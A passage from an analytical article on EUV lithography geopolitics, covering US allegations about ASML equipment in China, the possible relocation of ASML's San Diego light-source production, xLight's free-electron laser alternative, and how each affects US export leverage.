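China could also skip some of this work by getting hold of an ASML machine. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, raised that possibility with ASML's senior leaders in April 2026, two months before Bloomberg reported the dispute.

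ASML responded by circulating a document called "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" among officials in Washington. According to TechSpot's summary of the Bloomberg report, ASML counts 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 that customers have taken out of service, none of them in China. ASML also says that it automatically detects when a machine behaves abnormally or loses its connection, and that customers cannot move one without its help.

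This argument is strong for complete machines in use. ASML would notice if a factory unplugged one and shipped it to China, and outsiders can roughly check the total of 340 against ASML's quarterly sales reports. The argument is weaker for the 26 retired machines, which presumably no longer send ASML data, and monitoring cannot track a loose part.

The American officials allege that ASML shipped EUV-related equipment to Chinese customers, which ASML denies. They have published nothing to support the allegation, and they did not say they had proof that a complete machine was in China. They also accuse the company of bad faith, partly because it rushed to ship some DUV machines before the Dutch restrictions took effect. That might explain why they distrust ASML, but it isn't evidence that the company shipped EUV equipment. TechSpot notes that the officials have not explained why they have taken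 no public enforcement action over such a serious suspected violation.

The two sides may be partly talking about the same equipment. If Reuters' sources are right, a machine in Shenzhen makes EUV light and contains parts from older ASML machines. Someone with incomplete intelligence about it could easily mistake it for a working ASML machine. This is a guess, but it would fit both Lutnick's suspicion and ASML's count. ASML's denial would also hold, since it covers only what ASML itself shipped, not what others resold.

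American law still applies to parts from San Diego when they are resold, so anyone who sold a used droplet generator to Shenzhen without a licence would probably be breaking it. But officials would have to find the seller, and the intermediaries are used to make that difficult.

### Could ASML move the work out of San Diego?

ASML could probably make the San Diego parts elsewhere, because it owns the designs, has factories in four other countries and would have to move only a few hundred production jobs. But it would need years to do it well.

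The easiest step would be to stock more San Diego modules in Veldhoven, which would give ASML more time in a dispute but would not end the dependence. A second production line for droplet generators and refill modules would do more to reduce it. The Shenzhen project gives some idea of how long this would take. China began recruiting in 2019 and had EUV light about six years later, without ASML's drawings or its suppliers' help. ASML would have both, so two to four years seems a reasonable guess for a second line, including the time chipmakers would need to test the new modules.

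Moving the research would be much harder. The engineers in California have worked on this source since before ASML bought Cymer, and many of them would not emigrate. They are still central to the source's future. ASML presented its 1,000-watt source at the San Diego site, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. This suggests that ASML is not preparing to leave, though it would have good reason to keep such plans quiet.

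The US government could also hinder an attempt to copy the light source abroad. American export law covers technology as well as goods, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could require a licence before ASML's San Diego site sent drawings and process instructions to a new foreign factory. ASML would have to copy the work before relations with Washington became bad enough for the Bureau to refuse the licence.

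Moving production of the light source abroad would protect ASML only against a supply cut-off, because the chips in the finished machine would still bring it under US law. The move would also hurt ASML politically, as the company sells to American chipmakers and needs support in Congress while the MATCH Act is pending. A second production line makes sense as insurance only if ASML thinks a cut-off is a real possibility.

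### xLight's particle accelerator

xLight, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, wants to replace the tin source with a free-electron laser. The light comes from fast electrons, so there is no tin to clean up:

1. An accelerator brings a beam of electrons close to the speed of light.
2. The beam passes through an undulator, a long row of magnets whose poles alternate, which makes the electrons wiggle from side to side.
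3. The wiggling electrons give off light.
4. The light pushes the electrons into thin slices that radiate in step, which makes it far more intense.

The wavelength depends on the magnets and on the energy of the electrons:

λ = λᵤ / (2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

Here λᵤ is the length of one full cycle of magnets, K measures their strength, and γ is the electron's total energy divided by its energy at rest, which is 0.511 million electronvolts (MeV). With a cycle of 3 centimetres and K = 1, an electron needs about 660 MeV to produce light of 13.5 nm. Raising the energy to about 1,700 MeV would shorten the wavelength to 2 nm, the shortest that xLight says it can reach (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). Today's scanners could not use such light because their mirrors reflect only wavelengths close to 13.5 nm.

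An accelerator is far too big to fit inside a scanner. xLight's conference slides show one in an underground vault, with mirrors steering the light into the factory. The company says one laser could supply up to 16 scanners, while *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025) puts the number at 20 or more. Sharing a laser would spread the cost, but a breakdown could stop all the scanners at once, so a chipmaker would want a spare laser.

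The case for the change is mostly about electricity and power. ASML's type of source turns only about 0.1% of the electricity it uses into EUV light, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (财联社) in *马斯克的新挑战* (2026). At that rate, a 600-watt source draws about 600 kilowatts. The same article describes the source's small size, only a few cubic metres, as a big advantage. Nguyen's conference abstract from xLight, *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography* (2026), adds that plasma sources are poorly suited to the shorter wavelengths that chipmakers may want later.

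ASML gives xLight what van Gerven calls basic support, but describes its own source as the "preferred current and future solution". It argues that beyond 1,000 watts other factors limit a machine's speed, such as how fast the stages can accelerate and how sensitive the wafer's coating is. If so, a far stronger source would add little in today's machines. Each company has an interest in promoting its own source over the other's, and chipmakers cannot judge between them until a free-electron laser has run in a factory.

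The US government has funded an attempt to copy or replace the light source by xLight, a company chaired by former Intel chief executive Pat Gelsinger. In December 2025 NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, signed a non-binding letter of intent to give xLight up to $150 million in return for $150 million of equity. The stake could make the government xLight's largest shareholder, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bowden's *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives* (2025). The award became final on 2 June 2026, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). Later that month xLight was in talks to raise another $350 million from private investors.

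xLight is building the prototype at a research centre in Albany, New York, and plans to start using it in 2028 with existing EUV machines. Elon Musk has also shown interest. Asked about a large ring in a video of Terafab, his planned chip complex, he replied "FEL FTW", meaning "free-electron laser, for the win". Cailian Press points out that he would still need ASML to supply scanners that work with it. By September 2026 ASML had turned away from the idea and was committing itself to 1,000-watt plasma sources, according to Shilov (2026), in *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*. A month earlier xLight had still been hoping for a deal with ASML, as Liang (2026), in *xLight bets on EUV light source, eyes ASML deal*, reported.

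xLight has American competitors too. van Gerven (2026), in *Another contender emerges to challenge ASML’s EUV source tech*, lists Substrate and Tau Systems, which wants to shrink the accelerator by using laser pulses in a plasma to speed up the electrons.

### What would an American successor change?

American engineers in San Diego already lead the development of the light source that xLight wants to replace. Lutnick left this out when he presented the xLight investment as a way to win back a technology that America had "ceded" to others. If xLight succeeded, one American supplier would replace another, and the main difference would be that the new supplier would not be owned by a Dutch company.

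xLight's whole light source, including the laser, would be an American product, so Washington could require a licence to export it anywhere. A Chinese factory whose scanners ran only on this source would need American permission to operate them. That would be close to the veto people already imagine Washington has. If xLight ran the lasers itself and sold light as a service, as it suggests, American officials could even order it to switch them off.

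If an accelerator replaced the light source, the American share of the scanner itself would fall. The de minimis calculation counts only parts exported with the machine. A scanner that ASML shipped without a source would contain no droplet generator, and an accelerator under a factory in Taiwan would not be part of the scanner. This would not matter under the December 2024 rule, which depends on chips, but it would if a later government returned to the old 25% test.

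The US would have the stronger veto only if ASML stopped making tin sources. As long as ASML offers both kinds of scanner, a customer worried about Washington can buy the one with a built-in tin source. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would have reason to do so, because a cut-off of xLight's lasers would hit them directly, whereas a cut-off of today's American light source would hit ASML first.

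The US government's stake in xLight would add little to its power over exports, because export law already covers any company in California. But the stake would give officials a reason to want xLight's sales to grow, which may make them less willing to block a large order.

Other countries also have expertise in accelerators. China has free-electron lasers for research in Dalian and Shanghai, although these produce far too little average power for a chip factory. Chinese engineers would have less to learn from scratch than they did with tin-based light sources, but they would still need somebody to make the mirrors.
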